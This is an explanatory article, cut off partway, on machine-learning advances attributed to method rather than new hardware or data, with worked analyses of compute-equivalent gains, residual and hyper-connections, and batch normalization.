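# Machine-learning advances that arrived without new hardware or data

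## What "without new hardware or data" means and how it can be measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Most of its well-known products since 2012, from image classifiers to chatbots, are neural networks trained on large data sets with large amounts of computing power. A number of advances, however, seem to have needed only a better method, without a new chip or data set. They run counter to a common account of the field's history, which credits faster chips and larger data sets with making decades-old methods work. It is hard to establish whether these advances really needed neither, and doing so requires defining some terms.

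### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It works in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear operation and passes the new list on. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last produces the answer, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels.

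The parameters start out random, and so do the answers. For each batch of examples the computer works out the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are, and then the gradient: for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. This calculation runs backwards through the network, from the last layer to the first. Each parameter w then moves a small step against its gradient,

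w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this thousands or millions of times. Researchers judge the result by the validation loss, the same error on examples that the network never saw in training.

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, it is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with a billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Compute therefore depends on the amount of data, and training the same model on one reading of twice as much text doubles the compute.

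Hardware capacity, as distinct from compute, is the number of operations per second that the available chips can do. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second needs two weeks for the run above, and a hundred such chips need a little over three hours. An advance can therefore arrive "without new hardware" and still use far more compute than anything before it, if its inventors ran existing chips for longer or bought more of them.

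### The account that credits compute and data

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known statement of the compute half of this input-driven account. Sutton argues that the cost of computation fell exponentially over seventy years of AI research, but researchers worked as if the computing power available to them would stay fixed. They therefore built their own knowledge of chess or speech into their programs. This helped at first and then stopped helping, and cruder methods that could use more computation overtook it. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

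In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton advises researchers to look for methods that keep improving as computation grows. People often cite the essay for the broader claim that ideas matter little, but search and learning are themselves methods that someone had to devise. A new network design that lets researchers use more compute fits his lesson.

The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made the case for data in 2016 in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short contribution to the online forum Edge. The piece lists six celebrated advances with the age of the algorithm and the age of the data behind each.

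| Advance | Algorithm, and its age at the time | Data, and its age at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, same year |
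| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | More than fifty Atari games, 2 years |

The algorithms in Wissner-Gross's list were on average about eighteen years old when the advances came, and the data less than three. He infers that data was "perhaps" the limiting factor. The timing supports this but isn't enough to establish it. Most of the algorithms he lists are "variants" of the old ones, and the advances may have come from the changes. Computers also became much faster over the same decades, so a shortage of compute would explain the delay as well as a shortage of data would. For example, Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory to massive search on special hardware, while Wissner-Gross attributes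 it to a book of recorded games.

Jack Morris, who works on language models, pushed the data argument further in a 2025 essay, published in Freethink as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He counts four breakthroughs and pairs each with a source of data that nobody had used at scale before. Deep networks made it possible to learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The Transformer, the network design behind most present-day language models, did the same for the text of the web. The third breakthrough was training on human ratings of a model's answers, and the fourth was reasoning models, which learn from "verifiers" such as calculators and compilers. He suggests that the underlying mechanisms all existed by the 1990s.

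His argument depends on supposing that, without the Transformer, researchers would have settled for the older LSTM (a network that reads text one token at a time) or something else, and learned much the same from the same web. In support, he describes a team that spent about a year adjusting a rival design in hundreds of ways until it matched the original Transformer on the same data. This is some evidence that data limits performance, but the match also took a year of work on method, and a tie at one scale doesn't show whether it would hold at others. Experiments that trained LSTMs and Transformers side by side found a gap that widened with compute.

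AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition competition in 2012, fits the input-driven account best. Its basic design, the convolutional network, slides the same small filters across the whole image and goes back to 1989 on Wissner-Gross's dating, while the ImageNet dataset had been available for about two years. The hardware had changed too. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of graphics processing units (GPUs) for training, which let networks grow much larger. The account still needs a small correction, because manufacturers had developed GPUs to render graphics, and somebody had to realize that they could train networks and write the software for it.

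### Five questions for every case

AlexNet is easy to classify because its algorithm was old and its hardware and data were new. Most later advances are harder, and five questions help separate the contribution of the idea from that of the hardware and data.

1. **Did it run on hardware already in use?** Nearly every advance passes this test, since researchers can only use chips that exist. A "yes" is necessary for the claim that an idea did the work, but proves little.
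2. **Would it have run on the hardware of years before?** This is a harder test. If the method would have worked five years earlier in a tolerable time, then the missing piece was the idea.
3. **Did it need new data?** A method that does better than its predecessor on the same benchmark did not. The difficult cases are those in which the method's main merit is that it can digest a larger collection.
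4. **Does the gain survive in small training runs?** If it does, the idea helps people with little compute, and would have helped earlier generations as well.
5. **How much compute did finding it take?** The final run may be cheap and the hundreds of failed trials before it expensive.

A compute overhang is computing power that is already available but that existing methods cannot turn into better results. Sutton's account allows for one, since he writes that progress came when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", and years may pass between the two. The Transformer is a likely example. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before. An overhang does not settle whether the idea or the hardware deserves the credit, because the idea would have been useless without the idle capacity.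 Some researchers also hold that the hardware of the day largely decides which ideas succeed.

### Putting a number on an idea

The usual measure of a better method is its compute-equivalent gain, the ratio of two amounts of compute at equal performance:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs.

If an old method takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain validation loss and a new one takes 10²⁰, the gain over the old method is 3. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" to measure improvements that developers add to a model after its main training. They train a model with compute C, measure its performance, add the improvement and measure again. They then estimate the compute C′ at which the unimproved model would reach the higher score. The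 gain is C′ divided by C.

The estimate of C′ is the weak point, because often nobody has trained the larger model, so published results give only a lower bound. Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. The gain was different on other question-answering tests, and Davidson and colleagues warn that such a figure applies to one benchmark and one family of models, whereas more training compute tends to improve performance generally.

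Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, explains the measure with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method moves the line to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. If the new line is parallel to the old one (with compute on a logarithmic scale), the gain is the same at every scale and is called scale-independent. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run and is called scale-dependent. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, add that a scale-dependent advance may bring no benefit at low compute, or even make results worse.

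An example with invented numbers shows how much hangs on the difference. Suppose that the loss of the old method, above a floor that no model can get under, falls in proportion to 1/C^0.06, where C is training compute. Formulas of this kind are known as scaling laws. A "steady" new method has the same exponent, 0.06, and simply needs a tenth of the compute. A "growing" method has the exponent 0.08. Setting the losses of the old and the growing method equal gives

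C_new ∝ C_old^(0.06/0.08) = C_old^0.75,

so the gain, C_old/C_new, grows as C_old^0.25: tenfold for every ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Let the two methods break even at 10¹⁴ FLOP.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Steady method needs | Gain | Growing method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 10 | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 10 | 10¹⁷ | 10 |
| 10²² | 10²¹ | 10 | 10²⁰ | 100 |

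Anyone who tested both methods only against an old-method run of 10¹⁸ FLOP would think they were equally good. Suppose a laboratory adopts the method whose gain grows with the budget, starting at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and over some years raises its budget a thousandfold to 10²⁰ without changing anything else. Its first models match an old-method model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its last match one trained with 10²². An observer who keeps the old method as the baseline sees the gain rise from 10 to 100 and may well report years of steady progress in algorithms, although the laboratory used the same method throughout.

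Giving compute all the credit would be just as wrong. Without the growing method, the final result would have needed a hundred times as much compute, which may be more than anyone could pay for. If the budget had stayed at its starting level, though, the method's gain would have been only a factor of 10. Both comparisons use the same table, but the first removes the method and the second removes the increase in budget. The steady method avoids this problem because its gain is a factor of 10 at every budget.

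A claim that algorithms improve by a given amount each year means little without the baseline and the scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows this with real designs. It writes the gain as a function f(C) instead of a single number, meaning that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. It then considers a series of Transformers, each with more compute than the last, that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The measured gain of the series over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. The 63% is extrapolated from small experiments, and the factor of 2 comes from other papers' estimates, which later work disputes, but the gain would still depend on the baseline if these figures were different.

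The ratio also has limits. If the old method stops improving before it matches the new one, no amount of compute will let it catch up, and the gain is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that some valuable methods don't reduce the operation count. FlashAttention, a way of organising a Transformer's calculations, saves time and energy on the same chips without changing the number of FLOP. Epoch AI counts better data as part of the same gain, because cleaner text also lowers the compute needed for a given capability. This makes it harder to tell whether an advance arrived without new data, since a large gain may reflect a better selection of text with no change in the network or its training.

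Four kinds of evidence help answer the five questions. Detailed case histories of single advances can establish which chips and data the inventors had, but the famous successes are not a fair sample. Estimates from many published models show how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen, but the effect of new ideas is hard to separate from that of the data and growing budgets that came with them. Controlled experiments, which hold the hardware or the data fixed and change the method (or the reverse), come closest to isolating a cause, usually at a small scale. Counts of the compute that researchers used in their search test whether an idea that took little compute to use also took little to find.

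## Residual connections

A residual connection adds the input of a few layers to their output. Four researchers at Microsoft Research used it in an image classifier in 2015, and it is now a standard part of large language models. It has no parameters and needs only one addition per output value, so researchers can compare networks with and without it at the same size, on the same data and with almost the same compute.

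### Why deeper networks trained worse

Image classifiers improved after AlexNet largely by becoming deeper, and by 2015 the leading ones had 16 to 30 layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, tested whether adding more layers would keep helping. They trained "plain" networks, which stack layers one after another, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, and one with 110 layers got more than 60% of the images wrong.

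The deeper plain networks had a higher error on the training images themselves, so overfitting couldn't explain their worse performance. An overfitted network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, so its training error is low. The deeper networks also had enough capacity. Adding 36 layers that copy their input unchanged to a trained 20-layer network produces a 56-layer network that gives exactly the same answers. A 56-layer network at least as good as the shallow one must therefore exist, but the training procedure was failing to find it. Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem. On ImageNet, the deeper plain network was still worse when they let the training run three times as long.

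### How the connection works

Their remedy was to change what a block of two or three layers has to learn. If x is the input of the block and F(x) is what its layers compute, the output becomes

y = x + F(x).

A residual connection adds a block's input, x, to the output of its layers, so a block that should leave its input unchanged only needs weights near zero. Without the added x, the same layers would have to learn to reproduce their input through several multiplications and non-linear steps, which seems to be hard for gradient descent.

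The addition also changes how the gradient travels back. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked this out for a chain of N blocks. The final value is the first input plus everything that the blocks add along the way, x_N = x_0 + ΣF_i(x_i), so the gradient at the start of the chain is

∂L/∂x_0 = ∂L/∂x_N · (1 + ∂/∂x_0 ΣF_i(x_i)).

The 1 comes from the added input. It delivers the gradient of the last block directly to the first, whatever the weights in between.

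A simplified calculation, in which every layer multiplies the signal by a single number, shows the size of the effect over 50 layers.

| Effect of one layer on the signal | What remains after 50 layers |
|---|---|
| Plain layer, × 0.9 | 0.5% |
| Plain layer, × 1.1 | 117 times the original |
| Residual layer that subtracts 1%, × 0.99 | 61% |
| Residual layer that adds 1%, × 1.01 | 1.6 times the original |

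A plain layer needs luck or careful design to keep its factor very close to 1, while a residual layer with small weights has a factor near 1 automatically. A residual layer can still have a factor of 0.9 if it subtracts 10% of its input. In practice, residual layers do make small changes. He and colleagues measured the layer outputs in their 2015 networks and found them generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks.

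This arithmetic describes the vanishing gradient, a problem known since the 1990s, but it probably does not explain the 2015 result. The plain networks in the experiments used batch normalization, which rescales the signal inside the network, and He and colleagues checked that the gradients had a healthy size. They thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause and guessed that deep plain networks may learn extremely slowly, but they left the question open.

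"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" (2016) reports experiments that support the claim that shortcuts should pass their signal on unchanged. The experiments altered the shortcut in all 54 blocks of a 110-layer residual network, which originally had a test error of 6.61% on CIFAR-10. Halving the signal on every shortcut leaves only 0.5⁵⁴ of it, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, after the last block, and training failed. When the output of the layers in each block was halved as well, the network trained, but its test error was 12.35%. Replacing each shortcut with a small learned layer gave 12.22%. Those learned layers could have copied their inputs, making the network equivalent to the original, but its training error was higher. This again suggests that the problem lay in the training procedure, not in what the network could represent.

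### What the comparison with plain networks found

The main test used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes. The table gives the share of 50,000 validation images for which each network's top prediction was wrong, along with the operations needed to process one image. VGG-16 was one of the leading networks of 2014.

| Network | Billion multiply-adds per image | Error |
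|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 15.3 | 28.07% |
| Plain, 18 layers | 1.8 | 27.94% |
| Residual, 18 layers | 1.8 | 27.88% |
| Plain, 34 layers | 3.6 | 28.54% |
| Residual, 34 layers | 3.6 | 25.03% |
| Residual, 50 layers | 3.8 | 22.85% |
| Residual, 152 layers | 11.3 | 21.43% |

At 18 layers, residual connections made almost no difference to the final error, although the residual network learned faster early on. At 34 layers, they lowered the error by 3.5 percentage points. The added depth made the plain network slightly worse and the residual network much better.

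The 152-layer network was eight times as deep as VGG and still needed less computation. The residual connection made the extra depth useful, but the table shows that other changes reduced the computation. The plain 18-layer network, which had no residual connections, already matched VGG-16's accuracy with about an eighth of the operations, so that saving came from a leaner layout and from methods such as batch normalization. Going from 34 to 50 layers then added almost no computation because the deeper network used a "bottleneck" block, which shrinks the signal before the operation that needs the most computation and expands it again afterwards.

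The compute-equivalent gain from the connection alone is hard to estimate. A plain network that gets worse with more layers will never catch up by adding them, so the gain is undefined if compute is added only through depth. Plain networks could still improve in other ways. One that He's team had published earlier in 2015 had an error of 24.27%, lower than that of the 34-layer residual network in the table. None of the plain networks in their comparison came near the 152-layer result. The researchers won the 2015 ImageNet competition by averaging the answers of six residual networks, which gave a top-5 error of 3.57%. Top-5 error is the share of test images for which the right label is not among the five best guesses.

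### Hardware, data and scale

The data were old. He and colleagues used the 2012 version of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 dates from 2009.

Residual networks were trained on ordinary hardware. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports training its CIFAR-10 networks on two GPUs. The 2016 paper, "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks", reports that a 200-layer ImageNet network took about three weeks on eight GPUs, which it describes as on par with VGG. By a rough estimate, training the earlier paper's 152-layer network took around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight chips each sustaining 10¹² operations a second would finish in about two weeks. The estimate assumes up to 600,000 steps of 256 images each, or about 154 million images, at 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image. It counts two operations per multiply-add and assumes the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward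 pass.

Residual networks could probably have been trained years earlier. On chips a quarter as fast, the 200-layer network would have taken three months on eight GPUs, which is slow but feasible, and the 34-layer network needs far less compute. The small experiments are stronger evidence. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 1,001-layer network on CIFAR-10 in about 27 hours on two GPUs. Training time grows in proportion to depth, so a 100-layer network would take about three hours, or a little over a day on chips a tenth as fast.

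The benefit of residual connections depends much more on depth than on total compute. On ImageNet, they did not improve the accuracy of an 18-layer network, even though it used many times more operations than any of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, which gained a great deal. The test error of residual networks on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.75% with 20 layers and 270,000 parameters to 6.43% with 110 layers and 1.7 million. At 1,202 layers, the training error was below 0.1%, but the test error rose to 7.93%. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. Someone with little compute could therefore have used the idea if they had a reason to build a narrow network with dozens of layers.

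Kaiming He and colleagues did not report how much compute they used to search for the design, but they were working under limits. They chose the bottleneck block to limit training time, and in 2016 they cut short a set of ImageNet experiments for lack of resources.

### Earlier forms and the dispute over priority

The additive path is older than 2015. Sepp Hochreiter analysed vanishing gradients in recurrent networks in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. These networks read a sequence one step at a time and apply the same weights at every step. During training, a recurrent network that reads a hundred words behaves like a network a hundred layers deep. Hochreiter and his supervisor Jürgen Schmidhuber addressed this problem in the mid-1990s with the LSTM, whose memory cell keeps its old content and adds new content to it. Learned gates, with values between 0 and 1, control what enters and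 leaves the cell. Because the cell adds to its memory instead of recomputing it, the gradient can pass back through many steps without shrinking.

Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland later moved this mechanism from steps in time to layers. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, a short paper from May of that year, gave each layer a gate T that sets how much of the output is new and how much is a copy:

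y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)),

where H(x) is the layer's ordinary computation. They started the gates nearly closed, so that an untrained network mostly copied its input forward. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained plain and highway networks with 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers and about the same number of parameters per layer, after a search for good settings for both types. The plain networks got much worse with depth and the highway networks did not. A longer version followed in July, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, which puts the training loss of the 100-layer highway network more than a hundred times below that of a plain network of similar size.

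Kaiming He's paper appeared in December. Schmidhuber has since claimed priority, arguing that a residual network is a highway network with its gates fixed open. The algebra partly supports this claim. The highway paper's general formula has two separate gates, and setting both to 1 gives y = H(x) + x. But the networks it tested used the coupled form above, in which a layer can add more new content only by copying less of its input, so the two gates could never be fully open at once.

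Kaiming He and colleagues had cited highway networks as concurrent work, noting that residual shortcuts have no parameters and never close, and that highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy beyond a hundred layers. In the 2016 experiments on a 110-layer network, the best version with coupled gates had an error of 8.70%, against 6.61% for plain addition. A version that gated only the shortcut, and started with it almost fully open, reached 6.91%. The closer the gated network came to plain addition, the better it did. Schmidhuber's group thus used an additive path and showed that it makes very deep networks trainable, while He's group found that the gates were unnecessary and showed how well networks without them performed on a major benchmark.

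The dispute matters here because the two sides date the idea differently. If the mechanism dates from the LSTM, it went unused in image recognition for twenty years, as the input-driven account would predict, but if it dates from 2015, it worked almost as soon as someone thought of it.

### Did the idea wait for compute?

The best argument that residual connections depended on new hardware and data is that they did little for the accuracy of an 18-layer network. Before 2014, very few people trained image networks deeper than that, so residual connections would have helped them little. Training deeper networks was worthwhile only with a large image dataset and enough GPUs to use it. The recurrent case fits this explanation well. Long sequences make even a small recurrent network deep, so researchers working on them ran into the difficulty of training deep networks on the computers of the early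 1990s and solved it soon afterwards.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments needed little compute, and the degradation showed up in networks with under a million parameters. Before 2014, researchers were held back partly by a lack of other methods. Very deep plain networks often failed to start learning until better initialization (the choice of random starting weights) and normalization arrived, and only then could anyone see that these networks still ended up worse than shallower ones. Two groups then found closely related solutions within seven months. Growing compute probably influenced when people looked for the idea, by making deep image networks interesting, but a lack of compute probably did not stop it from working earlier. The hardware that trained VGG was probably available a year or two before the idea, and hardware that could train small networks had been available even longer.

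### Later explanations

The reason residual connections help is still not fully settled. Andreas Veit and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a residual network behaves like a collection of many shallower networks. A signal can pass through or skip each block, so two blocks give four routes, and every further block doubles the number. The 110-layer network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, routes. A typical route passes through only about 27 blocks, and the gradient can flow through the short ones. Earlier results from highway networks were compatible with this. When Srivastava and colleagues forced single layers of a trained 50-layer network to copy their input, the error on MNIST rose significantly for the early layers but much less for layers 15 to 45.

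In a geometrical account from 2018, Hao Li and colleagues plotted the loss around trained networks and found a much smoother surface in deep networks with the connections than without them. On a smooth surface the gradient stays reliable over the length of a step, so training goes faster. A third account concerns small disturbances. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared simplified networks over ten runs each and found that going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.5 times worse for the plain version and 1.5 times worse for the residual one. These accounts are compatible, and none implies that the connection is the only way to train a deep network.

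Some researchers have asked whether careful initialization could replace residual connections. The initialization methods available in 2015 could not, since both He's and Srivastava's plain networks used them and still degraded. *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) later showed that residual networks can be trained without normalization. Rescaling the starting weights made it possible to train networks of up to 10,000 layers, and with suitable regularization these networks matched the best results in image classification and machine translation. The paper is sometimes cited as evidence that initialization can replace residual connections, but all of its networks kept them.

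### Hyper-connections

The formula y = x + F(x) stayed almost unchanged for a decade. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, work from the Chinese company ByteDance, replaced the single path with several. The network keeps n parallel copies of the signal, usually four. Each block reads a weighted mixture of them, computes as before, and writes its result back to each copy with a separate weight. A small n × n matrix also mixes the copies with one another between blocks. In symbols,

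X_next = B·X + C·F(A·X),

where X holds the n copies, A the reading weights, C the writing weights and B the mixing matrix. Training sets all of these, and the ordinary residual connection is the special case with one copy and every weight equal to 1.

Zhu and colleagues tested the design on a language model with 7 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active per token, trained on 500 billion tokens. It converged 1.8 times as fast as the same model with ordinary connections, with a negligible increase in parameters and operations. If that is equivalent to training with 1.8 times the compute, it is a substantial gain for a change to the connections alone. With a single copy, the learned weights did slightly worse than the ordinary connection, so the benefit came from having several copies.

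Keeping four copies of the signal means moving roughly four times as much data between memory and processor, which operation counts don't include. The ByteDance group acknowledged this problem about six months later. *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the existing signal into parts instead of copying it, which used less memory but kept only some of the gain.

A more serious difficulty appeared at larger scale. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections, and its loss jumped suddenly after about 12,000 steps. The mixing matrices caused the jump. A signal passes through B at every block, so its overall scaling is the product of all the matrices. As in the 50-layer table, factors slightly above 1 multiply into very large ones. In this model, the matrices amplified the signal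 by a factor of up to about 3,000.

DeepSeek responded by restricting B to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such a matrix can only redistribute the signal among the copies. If two copies hold 10 and 2, and B gives each copy 70% of its own value and 30% of the other's, they become 7.6 and 4.4, and the total is still 12. Multiplying any number of these matrices gives another of the same kind, so depth no longer amplifies the signal. Xie and colleagues enforce the restriction by rescaling rows and columns in turn, twenty times for every matrix. Because this is approximate, some amplification remained, but its peak fell to about 1.6.

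DeepSeek compared the three designs at 27 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 46.7% with ordinary residual connections, 53.2% with hyper-connections and 53.8% with the restricted version. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was 59.0%, 63.0% and 63.4%. Most of the improvement came from the original hyper-connections, and the restriction mainly made them stable to train. The restricted version's advantage in loss over ordinary connections shrank only slightly as models grew from 3 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. The extra copies added 6.7% to training time, after DeepSeek wrote special code to reduce memory traffic and recompute some values instead of storing them.

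Much larger models have since used the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism and the training algorithm at the same time, so the results can't show how much the new connections contributed. They do show that the method works in training runs of more than 30 trillion tokens.

It is less clear which part of the design matters. When Xie and colleagues added its parts one at a time, the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total improvement in loss. But *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reported that a version without the mixing, which kept only learned weights for reading and writing, matched DeepSeek's version on models of 15 and 30 billion parameters and reduced the added training time at the largest scale from 7.0% to 2.4%. If other groups confirm that result, much of what DeepSeek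 built to stabilise the mixing was unnecessary.

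## Normalization and the Adam optimizer

When Kaiming He's team introduced residual connections in 2015, their networks already used batch normalization, which was introduced earlier that year. Most large networks now combine residual connections with some form of normalization and with Adam or an optimizer derived from it. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Normalization and Adam add little arithmetic to each training step, but they can greatly reduce the number of steps or the number of trial runs needed to find settings that work.

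### Batch normalization step by step

The values that reach a layer change in size as the layers before it learn. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), from Google, puts every value back on a standard scale, using statistics from the current batch of examples. Let x₁ to x_m be the values at one point in the network for the m examples in a batch. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Compute the mean, μ = (1/m) Σxᵢ.
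2. Compute the variance, σ² = (1/m) Σ(xᵢ − μ)².
3. Normalize each value, x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Rescale and shift the result, yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β, where training sets γ and β.

If four examples give 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance are both 5, and the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the previous layer's weights grew tenfold, the values would be 20, 40, 60 and 80, and step 3 would give the same four normalized values. A change of scale in one layer therefore can't multiply through the layers after it, which makes a large learning rate much safer. Step 4 preserves the network's flexibility, because training can restore the original values by setting γ to the standard deviation and β to the mean.

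The gradient also has to pass through the mean and the variance. Ioffe and Szegedy had tried computing them outside the gradient step, and training diverged. The gradient step would raise a parameter, the normalization would subtract the increase, and the loss would stay the same, so the parameter kept growing. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data, so its output for one image no longer depends on the other images in the batch.

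### What batch normalization saved

The main test used a variant of GoogLeNet called Inception, with 13.6 million parameters, on the 2012 version of ImageNet. The original network needed 31 million steps to reach its best accuracy, 72.2%.

| Network | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
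| The same with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The usually quoted 14-fold reduction in training steps is in the third row. Normalization alone reduced them by a factor of 2.3. To get the rest, Ioffe and Szegedy raised the initial learning rate and lowered it six times faster during training, removed or weakened two safeguards against overfitting, shuffled the images more thoroughly and distorted them less. The higher learning rate depends on normalization, since the original network's parameters grew to infinity at five times its usual learning rate. Some of the other changes might have helped the original network too.

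Fewer training steps also don't mean proportionally less computing time. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, describe batch normalization as surprisingly resource-intensive, because it takes extra memory and in some networks makes each gradient much slower to compute.

The data were three years old, and the hardware was a distributed system at Google similar to one from 2012. At 32 images a step, 2.1 million steps is about 67 million images, less than half the number probably used to train the 152-layer residual network. The method would also have run on much older machines. Ioffe and Szegedy first tried it on the MNIST digits, with three hidden layers of 100 units each and 50,000 steps of 60 images. That run takes roughly 2 × 10¹² FLOP, or about half an hour on a computer that sustains 10⁹ operations a second, as a good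 desktop machine could in the early 2000s. The normalized network learned faster and ended up more accurate. MNIST dates from 1998, when researchers already knew that networks train faster if their inputs have a mean of zero and equal variances. Seventeen years passed before normalization inside the network became standard, and a shortage of compute can't explain much of that delay. Lack of interest may explain more, because few people trained networks deep enough for drifting scales to be a serious problem.

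Batch normalization also let researchers choose starting weights and learning rates less carefully and waste fewer runs, a gain the step counts don't measure. With sigmoid units, an older type of non-linear operation that is hard to train in deep networks, the original Inception never did better than chance (one image in a thousand), while the normalized version reached 69.8%.

### The dispute over why it works

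Ioffe and Szegedy explained the benefit of normalization in terms of "internal covariate shift". Each layer learns from the output of the layers below it, and those layers change at every training step, so the layer has to keep adapting to changing inputs. They argued that normalization keeps these inputs stable. On MNIST, they tracked the inputs to a typical unit during training and found them much more stable in the normalized network.

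In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after every normalization layer. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, so each layer's inputs varied even more than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one and far better than the unnormalized one. Adding the same noise to the unnormalized network stopped it from training at all.

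The mean and variance of the inputs may be a poor measure of the shift, so the MIT group also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it update, which is closer to what the original explanation describes. By this measure, the normalized networks had as much internal covariate shift as the unnormalized ones or more. In a 25-layer network without non-linear operations, the unnormalized version had almost no shift, yet the normalized version trained far better.

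Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalization smooths the loss, as Hao Li's group found that year for residual connections. When Santurkar's group took a step along the gradient and recomputed it, the gradient changed less in the normalized network, by a factor of up to nearly a hundred, especially early in training. This would explain why normalized networks tolerate large learning rates. Three other ways of rescaling the values gave similar smoothness and similar gains, although they made the layers' inputs less steady than they were without normalization.

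The experiments are strong evidence against internal covariate shift as the explanation. They don't prove that smoothness is the cause, because smoothness and faster training appeared together and both may follow from something else, such as the control of scale. Brock and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, give a more specific explanation for networks with residual connections. Batch normalization shrinks the output of each block at the start of training, so the signal mostly follows the path that copies the block's input, and the gradients stay well-behaved. This can't explain the benefit in plain VGG networks, which have no such path. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore arrived at batch normalization through an explanation that was probably wrong, and showed by experiment that it worked.

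### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Batch normalization makes the output for one example depend on the other examples in the batch. Language models have to predict each word from the words before it, and if the statistics average over whole texts, information about later words can leak into the prediction of earlier ones. Batch statistics also become unreliable when batches are small, and a very large model may leave room in memory for only a few examples per chip.

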